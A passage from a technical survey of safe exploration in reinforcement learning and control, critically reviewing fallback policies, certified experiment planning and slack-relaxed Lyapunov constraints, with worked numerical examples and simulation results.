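where n is the number of state variables, σ the noise level and C a limit on the cost per step and the kernel. With this factor, Wendl and colleagues prove that the *expected* cost stays within the limit in every episode, with probability at least 1 − δ. But for γ = 0.99, C = 1, n = 4, β = 5 and σ = 0.1, the factor is 14,850. A standard deviation of just 0.001 in the first step would add 15 to the estimated cost, more than the whole limit of 10, so the system would never try anything new. In practice, Wendl and colleagues use the disagreement within a group of neural networks as the uncertainty and treat the size of the penalty as a setting. The proof doesn't cover this version.

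A learner that always falls back on the trusted policy makes no progress. SOOPER trains its new policy on simulated episodes that end as soon as the trusted policy would take over, and the learner then receives only the reward that the trusted policy could be expected to earn. This rewards the learner for finding better routes that don't trigger the fallback, and in the experiments it triggered the fallback less often as training went on. The theory limits the total reward lost over N episodes to a multiple of Γ^(7/2) √N, where Γ is the maximum information gain. This guarantees that the average loss per episode shrinks if Γ grows more slowly than N^(1/7), a condition that holds for very smooth kernels but not for many rougher ones.

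SOOPER stayed within the cost limit in all five simulated tasks whose physics differed from the physics used to train the trusted policy, and on a real remote-controlled car that had to get past three tyres. Over five repetitions, the car reached about twice the reward of its trusted policy. This is the strongest hardware result among the remedies in this section. As in the earlier race-car experiment, though, the limit on expected cost allows an occasional collision. Wendl and colleagues list limits on individual states, and learning without resets between episodes, as open problems.

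One experiment compared two fallbacks for a simulated robot, its trusted policy and a hand-written rule that braked. The robot had to reach a goal half as wide as the one the trusted policy had trained on. When learning started from the trusted policy, the robot stayed within the limit with the braking rule but learned more slowly than with the trusted policy as the fallback. Without that starting point, the robot did not learn the task within 200 episodes with either fallback. A fallback that can already do part of the task can therefore speed up learning as well as protect the system.

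### Learning whether the system can return

Exploration also ends if the system stays safe but can't get back to where it started. Brogat-Motte, Rudi and Bonalli (2025), in *Safely Learning Controlled Stochastic Dynamics*, learn the probability of returning along with the probability of staying safe. Their method certifies whole experiments in advance, so it doesn't have to find a safe action during one.

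An experiment consists of a control plan, described by a few numbers θ, and a duration T. The engineer supplies at least one plan that is known to be safe and to end in a *reset region*, from which the system can start again. The algorithm then works in rounds:

1. Run the current plan several times from the same starting conditions, since random disturbances make every run different.
2. Estimate how often the system was in the safety set at the chosen time, and how often it was in the reset region.
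3. Fit a smooth function to each of these probabilities, with an error bound that grows away from the tested plans.
4. Among the plans whose lower limits on both probabilities are high enough, choose the one with the greatest uncertainty.

The set of permitted plans always includes the initial ones. If uncertainty makes every new plan unacceptable, the algorithm can therefore repeat a known one, although it may learn little from doing so.

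The theorem guarantees that every chosen plan meets both limits and that exploration ends after finitely many rounds, again given bounds on the RKHS norms. For four state variables, two control parameters and a smoothness of 7, reaching an uncertainty of 0.1 takes about 270 plans with 23,000 runs each, or over six million runs in total, ignoring unknown constants. That many runs is feasible in a simulator but not with a drone.

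The safety probability also applies to each moment separately, so the chance of staying safe for a whole run can be much lower than the limit.

Brogat-Motte and colleagues simulated a vehicle moving in a square 20 units wide that contained a patch of strong random disturbances. The vehicle had to end each trip within 2.5 units of the centre. They ran 1,000 rounds with different limits, then tested the learned safety probabilities on plans from the whole range.

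| Required probability of safety and return | Mean squared error, safety | Mean squared error, return |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| 70% | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| 50% | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| No limit | 0.002 | 0.002 |

An error of 0.70 is very large for a probability, since it corresponds to a typical miss of 0.84. The fitted functions fall towards zero far from the data, so the model probably rated many harmless but untested plans as almost certainly unsafe. This is consistent with the theorem, which guarantees accuracy only for certified plans, but it shows that the algorithm learned little about the other plans when it had to be cautious.

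### Relaxing the constraint at a price

An optimiser can also avoid failure by breaking the safety condition when it has to. Tonini, Rastegarpour and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration for Nonlinear Processes Using Online Gaussian Process Learning*, do this for industrial processes. The engineer knows a linear model, and a GP learns the rest. Safety rests on a Lyapunov function V, which should shrink by a fraction λ at every step. The controller chooses the input u and a *slack* s ≥ 0 to minimise

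‖u − u_lin‖² + ρs

subject to

worst-case V(next state) ≤ (1 − λ)V(current state) + s

where u_lin is the input from the ordinary linear controller and ρ is the price of breaking the condition. The problem always has a solution within the input limits, because s can be as large as necessary.

If the penalty ρ per unit of slack is too low, the optimiser violates the safety condition even when a safe input exists. Suppose the linear controller's input falls short of a safe one by 2 units, and each unit of change reduces the required slack by 1. For a change of c, the objective is c² + ρ(2 − c), which is smallest at c = ρ/2 as long as ρ is at most 4. With ρ = 1, the optimiser changes the input by only 0.5 and leaves a slack of 1.5. The resulting input is fully safe only if ρ is at least 4.

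The invariance theorem, which guarantees that the system never leaves its certified set, covers only states where the condition holds with zero slack (s = 0). Suppose the certified set is V ≤ 1, λ is 0.1 and the system is at V = 1. With no slack, the next value is at most 0.9. A slack of 0.05 raises that limit to 0.95, which is still inside the set, but with a slack of 0.3 the next value can be 1.2, which is outside it. An engineer could restore the guarantee by capping the slack at 0.1 in that state, but then the optimisation problem could again have no solution.

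The theorem has a gap even without slack. Its certified set contains the states where some input satisfies the condition, but the proof shows only that V decreases. The system might move to a state with a smaller V where the model is more uncertain and no input satisfies the condition. To rule this out, the condition must have a solution at every state with V below the current value. Berkenkamp and colleagues established this with their grid check.

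In a simulation with two state variables, the method violated no constraints over 12 rounds, and the certified set grew by about 28%. But in the first three rounds, the GP's 95% intervals contained the true value at only 37% of the test points. The certificates were therefore least reliable when the controller had the least data, and the lack of violations doesn't show that they were correct. Tonini and colleagues warn that underestimating uncertainty can make the certified set too large, and they suggest recalibrating the uncertainty estimates.

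Tonini and colleagues also simulated three connected water tanks, whose levels had to stay between 45% and 87%. One level fell to 44.8% without the safety condition, but all levels stayed within their limits for about 2,000 seconds with it. They judge safety by constraint violations, the distance to the limits and the size of the certified set, none of which measures how often the controller used the slack. A brief relaxation may be acceptable in a water tank, where the operator can set the limits well inside the dangerous levels, but a drone close to the floor has no such margin.
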